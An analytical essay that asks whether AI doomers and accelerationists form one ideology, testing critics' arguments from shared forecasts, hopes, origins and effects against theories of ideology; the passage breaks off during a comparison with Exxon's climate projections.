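# Do Shared Forecasts About AGI Amount to a Shared Ideology?

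## Who says doomers and accelerationists share one ideology, and on what grounds?

AI doomers think that AI much more capable than people may well kill or disempower everyone, and they want governments to slow or stop the companies building it. AI accelerationists want those companies to go as fast as they can. Since 2023, some writers who belong to neither camp have argued that the two are versions of one ideology, partly because both expect AI to surpass human beings.

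Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known doomer. A self-taught AI researcher, he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and the web forum LessWrong in 2009, where a community of self-described rationalists grew up around him. He holds that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die, and he wants the law to shut down every project trying to build it. Tensions between the two camps are high. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in April 2026, Yudkowsky denounced the attack and partly blamed accelerationists, according to the Religion News Service (RNS) article *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). The accelerationist venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed the preachers of "an apocalypse cult".

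Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the best-known organised form of accelerationism. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose leading figures have shifted much of their attention to the risks of AI. In a late 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres quotes Verdon as putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero". Verdon's case for speed starts from thermodynamics. Living things turn usable energy into unusable energy faster than dead matter does, and intelligent ones do so faster still. Verdon concludes that the universe favours civilisations that consume ever more energy. On this view, building AGI is close to a duty, because it is probably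 the quickest way to become such a civilisation. Torres points out that this argument draws a conclusion about what ought to be from claims about what is.

Accelerationists use "doomer" as an insult, along with "decel", short for decelerationist, and many of the people they call doomers prefer to say they work on AI safety. Some accept the label. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, has described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI. Critics of both camps also use "doomer", often interchangeably with "effective altruist" or "longtermist". This is confusing because plenty of effective altruists work on poverty or farm animals and have no strong view about AI.

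### The other terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and some require consciousness. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from AGI to superintelligence. It might take many years, or it might be quick if AI systems can design their own successors. People who expect a fast takeoff often speak of the Singularity, a break after which the past no longer helps predict the future. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Doomers are alarmed mostly because they think nobody yet knows how to do this for a superintelligence.

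Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to remake the human species, producing "posthumans" who might be immortal, far more intelligent than anyone alive, or entirely digital. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority today. Longtermists reason that if humanity survives and spreads into space, nearly everyone who ever lives will live long after us, so whatever decides whether those people exist matters enormously. A longtermist can therefore fear AGI, which might kill everyone, more than a war or famine that leaves survivors.

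Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who began collaborating in late 2022, included these two views in the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism; Extropianism, a libertarian transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s; singularitarianism, the wish to bring about the Singularity; cosmism, which adds the goal of settling and redesigning the cosmos; the rationalism of Yudkowsky's community; effective altruism; and longtermism. Torres and Gebru treat the seven as one bundle of overlapping views.

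### The critics

Torres made the one-ideology claim early and in full in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023. Torres placed doomers at one end of a single community and accelerationists at the other. Between them were moderates such as the Future of Life Institute, which had just asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Torres argued that they all share a faith that advanced technology will bring a world of abundance and immortality.

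The claim reached a wider public that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within a week. Much of the press explained the affair as a battle between effective altruists and accelerationists, and several writers objected to that picture. Molly White complained in *Effective obfuscation*, published in the technology newsletter Citation Needed, that it left out everyone else. White argued that both movements assume a super-powerful AGI is just around the corner, and that both let rich people justify more or less whatever they were going to do anyway. In White's view, the people with something useful to contribute are AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI already does.

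The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow took up White's point within days, in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*. Doctorow wrote that on a graph of positions about AI, the two camps stand on the same spot, about a million miles from the people who worry about present harms. Doctorow argues that from far enough away, the matters two enemies fight over become too small to see, and cites the Seneca leader Red Jacket, who answered Christian missionaries by pointing to the quarrels among Christians. But the example works against Doctorow's argument, which depends on the differences between the camps being negligible. Red Jacket needed the differences between the churches to be real, since he was arguing that people who disagree so much can hardly claim to hold the one true faith.

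The political scientist Henry Farrell also makes a religious comparison in *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), an essay first published in The Economist. He begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, the French utopian who two centuries ago proposed a cult of scientific progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint, and whose followers split into feuding sects. Farrell argues that AI engineers are going through a similar schism, with one sect worshipping progress and the other terrified of a godlike machine. This claim is weaker than saying the two camps share one ideology, because a schism implies that they once belonged to the same church but leaves open how much they still have in common.

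In a late 2023 essay on accelerationism, Torres pictures ideologies on a map five feet square. Accelerationism and effective altruism lie about an inch apart, and both lie about three feet from AI ethics. From five steps back, the first two merge. Torres calls the quarrel between them a "family dispute", vicious in the way that family disputes can be.

Yet the same Truthdig essay also lists differences between the camps, which Torres calls "not trivial". Torres ranks their disagreement over whether AGI might destroy humanity as the most significant. Longtermists also want governments to regulate AGI projects, while most accelerationists are libertarians who think that competition is the best protection and that the answer to one dangerous AGI is a thousand good ones. The camps even differ over the final goal. Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible, while longtermists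 want it to contain as much moral value as possible, which may mean as many happy lives as possible. Torres's list of similarities is longer. It includes support for economic growth, a hope of settling the galaxy and a general dislike of regulation, though doomers make an exception for AGI and a few related technologies.

In 2026 Torres restated the case for sceptics in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* The essay begins with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley, where seventeen of the guests stand for real people, from Altman and Elon Musk to Yudkowsky and Verdon. The guests quarrel about whether a superintelligence should share human values and whether humans need to survive its arrival, but nearly all of them look forward to a conscious posthuman civilisation spread across the universe. Torres again grants that the communities behind the seven letters are distinct, and adds that some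 effective altruists do not belong in the bundle. The map is now six feet by four, and Torres and Gebru are more than five feet away from everyone else on it. Torres explains why people so alike detest each other by borrowing the phrase "narcissism of small differences", meaning that people with much in common grow oversensitive to what little divides them.

The map has no axes, so an inch on it has no meaning until someone says which beliefs it plots and how much each counts. If the axes were the chance that AGI kills everyone and how far governments should go to prevent it, Yudkowsky and Verdon would sit in opposite corners. Torres gives more weight to hopes for the far future, which puts the two close together. That weighting may be reasonable, but the inch results from it and so cannot be evidence for it.

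The hostility between doomers and accelerationists doesn't show how far apart their views are. Small differences sometimes cause great hatred, but calling this hostility "the narcissism of small differences" assumes the differences are already known to be small. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, who attacked the acronym in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, partly accepts that explanation. Brennan told RNS that many rationalists dislike Andreessen because their views resemble his in many ways, and that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan also describes parties at which half the guests think the other half is driving humanity to extinction, and people who believe that about one another have reason enough to be angry without any narcissism.

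The critics' texts contain four separate arguments. They rest on different evidence, and one of them can fail while the others stand.

### The argument from shared forecasts

1. Doomers and accelerationists both expect AI to match human intelligence soon and then to go far beyond it.
2. This expectation is so unusual, and so large in its consequences, that it separates those who hold it from everyone else.
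3. People who share such an expectation share an ideology, whatever else they disagree about.

So doomers and accelerationists share one ideology.

White and Doctorow come closest to arguing this way. Doctorow writes that, to anyone who does not take the talk of superintelligence seriously, the camps are nearly indistinguishable, "sharing as they do this extremely weird belief". Of the four arguments, this one raises the central question, because it would make a prediction an ideology regardless of what the predictors want. This depends on the third premise, which neither writer defends. Both infer directly from the strangeness of the belief that the people who hold it are alike.

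Doomers and accelerationists share a much narrower forecast than the one White describes and Doctorow mocks. White describes AGI as a truly sentient, hyperintelligent being, and Doctorow says both camps expect a language model to wake up. But doomers' fears don't depend on sentience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism, worries, among other catastrophes, that machines will replace people and not be conscious at all. Doctorow also says both camps believe an apocalypse is certain, caused by a "paperclip maximizer", a machine that destroys the world in the single-minded pursuit of some trivial goal. That is hard to reconcile with Verdon's near-zero estimate. The two camps do share the still striking belief that machines will probably outdo people at most intellectual work before long.

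The second premise was easier to accept in 2023 than it is now. In September 2026, Nathalie Maréchal, a critic of the AI industry, warned policymakers in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* that mainstream discussion now treats many of this worldview's conclusions as settled fact, including the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. But as a forecast spreads, holding it shows less about a person, and once it is mainstream it no longer distinguishes a sect.

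### The argument from a shared desired future

1. Leading doomers want a posthuman civilisation to spread through the universe, once somebody has made superintelligence safe.
2. Leading accelerationists want a posthuman civilisation to spread through the universe, and want to begin at once.
3. People who want the same ultimate future share an ideology, even when they disagree about timing and danger.

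So doomers and accelerationists share one ideology.

Torres argues mainly from the hopes the two camps share. This is a better argument than the one from shared forecasts, because people's hopes are ordinarily part of their ideology, while their expectations often are not. Torres supports it with the camps' own words. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, hopes in his book *What We Owe the Future* that a good future civilisation will also be a big one, with settlements in space, and Verdon writes of carrying the light of consciousness to the stars. In 2026 Torres described the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Verdon as identical twins apart from one disagreement, over whether superintelligence must adopt human values.

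Torres also argues, in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), that the shared hope is built into the idea of AI safety. The argument starts from Bostrom's term "existential risk", which Torres reads as covering any event that would prevent a cosmic posthuman utopia. If the alignment problem is the problem of building a superintelligence that causes no existential catastrophe, then an aligned superintelligence is by definition one that brings about the utopia. Torres limits this claim to the field as its founders conceived it. A programmer who wants a model to follow instructions, or a voter who wants AI not to kill anyone, wants alignment in the ordinary sense and need not have any opinion about posthumans.

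The argument from a shared future weakens the argument from forecasts. In the restatement for sceptics, Torres, the foremost advocate of the shared-ideology claim, makes wanting to create posthumans a necessary condition of belonging to the TESCREAL movement, while noting that Gebru might put it differently. By this definition, someone who expects superintelligence within five years but doesn't want posthumans is outside the movement, so a shared forecast is not enough for membership.

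That definition is narrower than the one Torres gave in June 2023, when a TESCREAList was anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. The newer definition requires a belief about how the future ought to go, which has to be shown for each person, and even people who meet it may want different things. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, accepts that many in the movement reject the view that AI should simply inherit the world from humanity, and instead want posthumans to be transformed versions of existing people, including themselves.

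### The argument from common origins

1. The doomers' ideas come down from the transhumanist and Extropian circles of the late twentieth century.
2. The accelerationists' ideas come down from the same circles.
3. Bodies of ideas with a common ancestor are one ideology.

So doomers and accelerationists share one ideology.

The historical premises are well supported. Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil took part in the Extropian movement, and Bostrom posted on its mailing list. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, through which the AI company DeepMind got early money from Thiel. Among the accelerationists, Verdon named his company Extropic and has said that e/acc contains pinches of cosmism. Farrell also gives the two camps a common origin, but he traces them to a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge predicted superhuman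 intelligence within thirty years and thought the result might be delightful or awful, which left room for both an optimistic and a pessimistic sect.

How much this history explains is in dispute. Torres thinks of the seven ideologies as "a single entity extended across time", like towns that have grown together until nobody can find the borders, and maintains that a full account of the race to superintelligence must include all seven. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told RNS that the acronym is highly polemical and that Torres and Gebru ignore the many strands in the history of AI that do not fit. The blog essay *Against TESCREALISM* objects more generally that a critic can always group a target with bad things and then condemn it by association. Torres can fairly answer that the connection here is real, because the members of this set knew one another, worked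 together and read the same documents.

Even if Torres is right about the history, common descent explains why the two camps resemble each other, for example why both talk about the Singularity or measure civilisations by how much energy they use, but it does not show that they agree now. Lutherans and Catholics share fifteen centuries of church history, but both sides still thought the Reformation mattered. Social democrats and communists came out of the same European workers' parties before the First World War, and within a few years of its end some of them were shooting at each other. To find out whether such groups still share a doctrine, we have to look at what they believe after the split.

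Two careers from the critics' own account show that people can share a history without sharing an ideology. Yudkowsky's institute began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with a stated mission to accelerate toward AI, which is what Verdon wants today. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the danger and now campaigns for a ban. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member of the TESCREAL movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres also worked as a research assistant on one of Kurzweil's books. Torres's historical ties to the movement are as clear as Yudkowsky's, but nobody concludes that Torres shares its ideology, because Torres has rejected it.

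### The argument from common effects

1. Doomers and accelerationists both draw attention to a future superintelligence and away from the harm that AI does now.
2. This helps the companies and investors who profit from AI.
3. Bodies of ideas that have the same effect, for the benefit of the same people, are one ideology.

So doomers and accelerationists share one ideology.

White's examples of neglected harm are the hidden labour behind AI systems, biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights, and White thinks it no coincidence that the neglect suits the powerful. Farrell gives the example of the global AI summit that the British government held in November 2023. The main programme dealt with existential risk and the promise of AI, and other questions went to a side event called "AI Fringe". The technology writer Rachel Coldicutt then organised a "Fringe of the Fringe" for subjects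 that still had no place, such as communities, transparency and power. In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) goes further and attributes a motive, arguing that the industry's warnings of a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims.

Farrell's summit is decent evidence that one subject crowded out others on one occasion, but not that the people on the main stage thought alike. Two election candidates can take up all the airtime because they disagree, and so crowd out a third without sharing a platform. Farrell seems to see this, since he complains about the quarrel between the two sides, which he compares to a black hole for attention. The third premise would be more plausible if an ideology were defined more by the interests it serves than by what its holders believe. But the conclusion would then be much weaker than it appears, because two people could share an ideology while disagreeing about what is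 true, what is good and what anyone should do.

### How the arguments run together

The critics seldom keep these arguments apart. White moves within a few lines from the forecast to its usefulness for the rich, which makes the forecast look like more than a prediction. Maréchal's essay groups more together in its account of one "AI cult". It moves from the promise of AGI that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, made to investors, to people who expect to upload their minds and become posthuman, and then to rule by oligarchs over a permanent underclass. Some people may well hold all of these beliefs. Musk, Maréchal's leading example, predicted in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity together within five years, and he speaks of preserving the light of consciousness.

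But the evidence for each part is different, and combining the parts makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. Quotations from longtermist philosophers about digital people are not evidence about an engineer whose only unusual belief is that AGI will arrive by 2030. Nor does that engineer's forecast show a wish to replace humanity or abolish elections. Combining the parts can also mislead the critics' opponents, who sometimes think that showing a forecast to be harmless also answers Torres, whose strongest evidence concerns what the camps hope for.

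## What must two groups share before they share an ideology?

Each of the critics' four arguments assumes that people who share a particular thing (a forecast, a hope, an ancestry or an effect) also share an ideology. Whether these assumptions are true depends on what an ideology is. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh complained in 1975 that scholars had hardly asked what gives a political doctrine its identity. Adams (1987), in *Philosophy, ideology and educational theory*, quoted the complaint and judged that no existing theory of ideology was adequate.

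Political scientists agree on a minimum. Knight (2006), in *Transformations of the Concept of Ideology in the Twentieth Century*, traced the word through a hundred years of the American Political Science Review. Its connotations went in and out of fashion, but scholars converged on three essentials: coherence, stability and contrast. The ideas in an ideology fit together, last, and set the people who hold them apart from others. John Gerring's survey of definitions, *Ideology: A Definitional Analysis* (1997), concluded that coherence was the one feature they all needed. The definitions contradicted each other on almost everything else, including whether an ideology must distort reality and whether only dominant groups have one.

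An ideology requires coherence between ideas, so a single prediction, such as that Japan's population will shrink, cannot be one. For White and Doctorow to be right, doomers and accelerationists must have attached the same additional ideas to their forecast.

### How ideas come to belong together

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) defined coherence in a way researchers could measure. He preferred the term "belief system", meaning a set of ideas and attitudes that constrain one another. In the simplest case, constraint is how well you can predict a person's other views from one of them. In his example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industries and taxing high incomes at much higher rates. A belief system is tighter when such predictions are more accurate.

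If you know only that someone expects superintelligence within ten years, you can guess that she has heard of the Singularity and has an opinion about alignment, but not whether she wants a treaty against superintelligence or a tax break for the people building it. Yudkowsky and Verdon share her expectation and want opposite things. So you can infer little, if anything, about a person's policy views from this forecast. You may be able to infer more about her hopes for posthumans, which would support Torres's argument, but quotations from the founders of movements can't show whether this is true.

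Converse's main thesis is that leaders, who think about politics all the time, hold beliefs that fit together far more tightly than those of their followers. A legislator known for cutting taxes and balancing budgets will probably oppose new welfare programmes. A voter who admires the tax cuts may want the programmes as well, and in Converse's day the Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the ones most insistent on lower taxes. Coppock and Green (2022) summarise his evidence as a set of weak correlations between the public's answers on different policies. Converse also cites an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered logically connected statements through a long questionnaire for students and never mentioned the connections. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers contradicted one another less, simply because they had thought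 about the statements in the same sitting. People who have argued on LessWrong for ten years will have spent far more time thinking about related claims together than an engineer who has read one alarming article about AI.

Logic explains surprisingly little of why political beliefs go together. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget, but few political beliefs contradict each other this clearly. Converse describes visitors to the Shakers, a celibate American sect who dressed plainly, held property in common and kept away from worldly politics. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to shun machines too, but the Shakers prized labour-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine. Emmett Shear's views are similarly surprising, because he is a doomer about human-level AI but "basically e/acc" about everything else. The beliefs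 that go together also change over time. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left.

Converse thought that a tiny number of people compose belief systems, which then spread as packages, so everyone else learns "what goes with what" but seldom why. This supports part of the critics' case, because the Extropians and their successors did combine AGI, immortality and space settlement into one package, and many people accepted all of it. But an engineer who forecasts AGI from a chart of improving test scores may never pick up the other ideas.

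Converse called an idea's importance within a belief system its "centrality", and he linked it to which idea a person gives up when two conflict. Suppose you like a party partly because it supports a policy you favour, and the party then turns against that policy. If you change your mind about either the party or the policy, the opinion you give up was the less central one.

Yudkowsky's change of mind about AI is an example. If Torres is right that Yudkowsky still hopes for a posthuman civilisation, then that hope was more central to his thinking than the wish to develop AI quickly, which he gave up. Torres would then be justified in giving the hope more weight. But Yudkowsky gave up that wish because of a single forecast about AI's danger, which Verdon does not share.

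In *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996), the British theorist Michael Freeden ranks the concepts in an ideology by position, as core, adjacent or peripheral. Liberty is at the core of liberalism, adjacent concepts such as democracy give it shape, and peripheral concepts connect it to particular times and policies. Two ideologies can contain the same concept and still differ, because they may give it a different position or a different meaning. AGI appears in the thinking of both camps, but Verdon treats it mainly as a means to a civilisation that uses more energy, while Yudkowsky organises everything else around its danger. Lindberg (2018), in *The VDP-triad in Ideational Analysis*, finds Freeden's scheme meagre, and it does omit a distinction that matters here, which is whether a core idea is a fact, a value or a proposal.

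### What an ideology contains

Lindberg, a Swedish political scientist, divides all political thought into values, descriptions and prescriptions. A description supports a prescription only when combined with a value. "The dam will burst tonight" is a reason to evacuate the valley only if the lives of the people in it matter. The point goes back to David Hume, and Torres used it against Verdon's argument from thermodynamics. It applies equally to the argument from shared forecasts. If Verdon cannot work out what to want from a fact about the future alone, then agreeing on such a fact does not by itself give him and Yudkowsky a common doctrine.

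Lindberg singles out Robert Levine's *The Arms Debate* (1963), which used the three categories to analyse the American dispute over nuclear rearmament and disarmament. Both sides believed that hydrogen bombs could destroy cities, but that shared belief did not unite them.

The political theorist Martin Seliger (1976) defined an ideology as any set of ideas that people use to explain and justify the ends and means of organised political action. By this definition, moderates have ideologies as much as fanatics do, and an ideology can be true. He also gave the most detailed list of an ideology's components, which are description, analysis, moral prescriptions, technical prescriptions, implements (the means of carrying out the prescriptions) and rejections.

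A typical doomer's description is that companies are racing to build superintelligence. The analysis is that nobody knows how to align it and that competition keeps anyone from stopping alone. The moral prescription is not to gamble with everyone's life, and the technical prescription is to halt training above some level of capability. The implements are laws, treaties and inspections. The doomer rejects the race and the people who justify it.

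A typical accelerationist agrees with doomers that companies are racing to build superintelligence, but is glad of it. The accelerationist's analysis is that competition protects people because many AIs will keep each other in check. The moral prescription is growth, the technical prescription is to build quickly, and the implements are private capital and freedom from regulators. Doomers are high on the accelerationist's list of rejections. The two camps therefore agree about most of the description, perhaps some of the analysis, and little else.

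Torres could reply from Seliger's own work. In *Fundamental and operative ideology*, Seliger (1970) distinguished two dimensions of political argument. As Lindberg uses the distinction, the fundamental level holds philosophical principles, world-views and ideas about human nature, and the operative level holds practical analyses and suggestions. Two factions can agree on the first and still disagree bitterly on the second. Torres's claim about the camps makes most sense as a claim about the fundamental level, and the accelerationist's different implements do not refute it. To establish the claim, though, Torres has to show that the camps share principles, and their agreement on a date for AGI does not show this.

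An ideology's followers can be compared with an epistemic community, a smaller kind of group that the political scientist Peter Haas described in a 1992 essay. Epistemic communities are networks of specialists that governments consult on technical problems, such as the ecologists who helped shape pollution control in the Mediterranean. Haas thought that members must share values and a common policy enterprise, as well as beliefs about what causes what and standards for judging evidence. He classed people who share causal beliefs but not values as a profession or a discipline. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while the Keynesians among them might form an epistemic community.

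*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) applies Haas's term "epistemic community" to many alignment researchers, whose common purpose is to reduce existential risk. Verdon could not join that community, because he opposes its purpose. Haas was not defining ideology, and many ideologies don't depend on experts. But he thought that even people with unusually similar views of cause and effect needed common values and a common purpose to count as a community.

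### An account on which shared expectations matter more

The critics get more help from *Shared Mental Models* (1994), by the economists Arthur Denzau and Douglass North, which starts with how people learn. Someone who buys bad bread soon finds out and tries another baker, but feedback on a choice between economic systems is slow and unclear. People therefore rely on mental models, simplified pictures of what causes what, which they learn largely from others. For Denzau and North, an ideology is a framework of such models that a group shares.

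Predictions about what will happen after superintelligence are among the hardest to test. Nobody has seen one, and if the doomers are right, nobody would learn from the mistake. This lack of feedback gives serious theoretical support to a premise that White and Doctorow leave undefended, that sharing such an expectation means sharing an ideology. People who share a strange and untested picture of the world have often learned it from one another, and it affects which dangers and opportunities they notice. For example, a doomer and an accelerationist both see a chatbot as an early version of something that will outthink us, while White sees it as a product that depends on hidden labour.

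Denzau and North's theory only partly supports the critics. They define an ideology as including a prescription for how to order the world, so people whose pictures of the world match but whose prescriptions conflict share at most half of one. A forecast is also much less than a picture of the world. Two farmers may both expect a wet summer, one because of a weather model and the other because of an aching knee. By Denzau and North's standard, we should ask whether doomers and accelerationists expect superintelligence for the same reasons and whether they agree about how the world will work once it exists. They plainly disagree about whether competition between AIs would protect anyone.

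Critics can draw a different argument from Adams. After rejecting the existing theories, he concludes that an ideology is a form of moral understanding built on a conception of human nature. Transhumanists in both camps share such a conception, since they think that human minds are nothing special and that people should improve on what evolution gave them. Somebody who wants to keep humanity roughly as it is disagrees with both camps about this. The argument doesn't depend on when people expect AGI, because a transhumanist who expected none for five hundred years would still share the conception, while a trade unionist who expects it next spring might not.

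### Four layers

These accounts differ in emphasis, but the components they mention fall into four layers: forecasts, values, political program and preferred institutions. Forecasts are claims about what will happen, and they are true or false regardless of what anyone wants. This layer also includes other factual premises, such as the belief that competition keeps AIs in check. Values are beliefs about what is good, what is bad and what we owe to whom. A political program is the set of laws and policies a group wants. Preferred institutions are the bodies a group wants to hold the power to decide, such as states, markets, companies, treaty organisations or local communities.

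Institutions need their own layer because people can agree on a policy and disagree about who should make it. Two campaigners may both want a limit on the size of AI models but disagree about whether a world treaty body or the towns where companies build data centres should set it. Conversely, supporters of rival parties agree that the same parliament should decide but want different policies from it.

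Ideologies are also commonly classified by who decides. Auburn University's *Ideology*, an entry in a glossary for politics students, recommends sorting them by how much government should direct economic, social and cultural affairs and how much should be left to individuals and voluntary organisations. On this scale, Yudkowsky and Andreessen are far apart on AI but may well be close on the rest of the economy, since outside AI both camps tend to dislike regulation.

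### Who is closest to whom?

The layers make it possible to test Torres's map, which places doomers and accelerationists very close together. The scores below are illustrative and describe three simplified characters, each of whom gets +1 for agreeing with a statement and −1 for disagreeing. Frontier AI means the most advanced systems at any given time.

| | Doomer | Accelerationist | AI-ethics critic |
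|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| A posthuman future is good | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Governments should restrict frontier AI | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| The state should decide | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The doomer differs from the accelerationist on two statements and from the critic on two others, while the accelerationist and the critic differ on four. The doomer's position is identical to the accelerationist's if we count only the forecast and the posthuman future, and to the critic's if we count only restriction and the state.

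Counting every statement equally is a choice. The four statements could instead have different weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄ in the order of the table. The distance between two characters is then the sum of the weights of the statements on which they differ. The doomer's distance from the accelerationist is *w*₃ + *w*₄, and from the critic it is *w*₁ + *w*₂. The doomer is nearer to the accelerationist than to the critic exactly when the forecast and the posthuman future together weigh more than restriction and the state. On Torres's 2023 map, effective altruism is an inch from accelerationism and about three feet from AI ethics. For the doomer to have the same relative distances, the first two statements must weigh about thirty-six times as much as the last two. Someone could defend that ratio, perhaps by arguing that replacing humanity matters far more than this decade's regulations.

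For any positive weights, the accelerationist and the critic are the farthest apart, and the doomer falls between them. The map of two neighbours and a distant outsider does not show this, because it does not give the doomer a separate position.

Small changes to the characters can matter as much as changes to the weights. With equal weights, a doomer who doesn't want posthumans scores −1 on the second statement and is three away from the accelerationist but one away from the critic. If instead the critic would rather leave decisions to local communities than to the state, the critic scores −1 on the last statement, and the doomer is two away from the accelerationist and three away from the critic. The last two statements may also count one disagreement twice, because people who want AI restricted usually want a state to do it. Merging them would again favor Torres's side.

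Bristow and colleagues compared the stereotypes of the alignment researcher and the AI ethicist and asked which parts were accurate. They found that the two groups differ in their values and in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. Alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas AI ethics gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both want strong regulation and support many of the same policy proposals.

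Bristow and colleagues also list many other questions that divide people, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether it is safe to publish powerful models for anyone to use. They reproduce several rival maps of opinion about AI and know of none that is comprehensive. The objection in *Against TESCREALISM* therefore applies to maps too, because a critic can pick the axes that put the target next to something bad. Critics can do this to people on any side. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. A map with that as its only axis would put Torres next to Yudkowsky and at the opposite end from Verdon.

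### Brennan's peasant

Brennan agrees with the critics that the two camps have a lot in common, but denies that this makes them one doctrine. Republicans and Democrats would look much alike to a medieval peasant, because both think that citizens should choose their leaders by voting, that people may criticise those in charge, and that the same laws should apply to everyone. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen can quarrel only because they agree on so much. Brennan lists four shared assumptions: human minds are not special, the future will soon become very strange, AI is among the technologies that matter most, and intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars.

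Brennan credits the acronym with making these assumptions visible to outsiders, but objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing but have no interest in transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the general concept of justice, which nearly everyone accepts, and particular conceptions of it, which people dispute. They write that the ideas Torres attacks belong to one conception of AI safety, and that people can accept the concept and work out a different conception.

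Torres answered the complaint about membership in an FAQ on the acronym, published at about the same time as Brennan's essay. Torres denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList, and gave the example of effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. The denial is hard to reconcile with the looser definition Torres gave in June 2023, but Torres has kept to the narrower position. It is a separate question whether the people who do belong share a doctrine or only the premises from which they argue with one another.

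The peasant example supports Brennan's argument less well than Brennan supposes. People often call liberal democracy an ideology, and fascists and defenders of absolute monarchy have fought it as one. The peasant correctly notices that both parties believe in it. Because he lives under a lord, whether people should choose their rulers at all matters more to him than which party they choose. Torres could take the peasant's side, since someone who doesn't want posthumans may see the choice between getting them quickly and getting them safely as a royalist sees the choice between two republican parties. One of Brennan's four assumptions, that our descendants *should* spread across the stars, is also an ambitious value and not just a premise of a debate.

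But if we describe ideologies broadly enough, we can group Torres with the TESCREALists too, as Brennan does. Brennan argues that Torres also cares about future people and engages in utopian thinking, so the quarrel is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". By that reasoning, Torres and Yudkowsky share an ideology and disagree only about what utopia should look like, which neither would accept. It also contradicts an earlier passage in the same essay, where Brennan writes that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists concerns facts, such as whether AI might drive us extinct within thirty years. That is a dispute over forecasts rather than values, so the quarrel cannot be exclusively about utopia.

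How finely to divide ideologies depends on the purpose. Lindberg compares the ideologies in textbooks to the pictures in a bird-watcher's handbook. Both are simplified types, whereas actual ideologies, like actual birds, are more or less similar to one another. Someone deciding whether humanity should have successors may reasonably group everyone who says yes. A legislator voting on a limit to training runs needs a finer division, because Yudkowsky and Verdon, who both belong to that group, will lobby against each other on it.

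The comparison with American parties also fails on an important point, the institutions each side prefers. The similarity the peasant notices between Republicans and Democrats is mostly there. They agree on who should decide, by what procedure, and that the loser should give way, and they fight over programs within that agreement. Doomers and accelerationists share forecasts and perhaps values, but they have no such agreement and differ even on whether governments or markets should settle the matter.

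A peasant who knows only that both parties believe in elections couldn't predict what either would do about taxes, and he would have no reason to blame the Democrats for a Republican tax cut. Similarly, critics who show that doomers and accelerationists share a conception of human nature can fairly criticize both camps for it, but they can't use that evidence to accuse the doomers of sharing Andreessen's hostility to regulation.

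## Are climate scientists and fossil-fuel advocates one camp because both accept that warming is real?

Many people who sell or defend fossil fuels agree with climate scientists that burning them warms the planet. If sharing a major forecast meant sharing an ideology, these people and the scientists would share one, which hardly anyone believes. Climate politics is therefore a good test of that premise, which White and Doctorow do not defend.

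### Exxon's projections

In 2015 journalists found internal memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning executives about potentially catastrophic warming since at least 1977. Many people then studied the wording of these documents. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, published in *Science* in January 2023, checked the company's numerical projections.

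Supran and colleagues went through 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications from 1982 to 2014 by scientists at Exxon, which became ExxonMobil after merging with Mobil in 1999. They kept the 12 documents that gave both projected temperatures over time and the greenhouse gas levels behind them. These contained 16 projections, and company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the 16, usually with academic collaborators. Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, in most cases from the year of publication to 2019.

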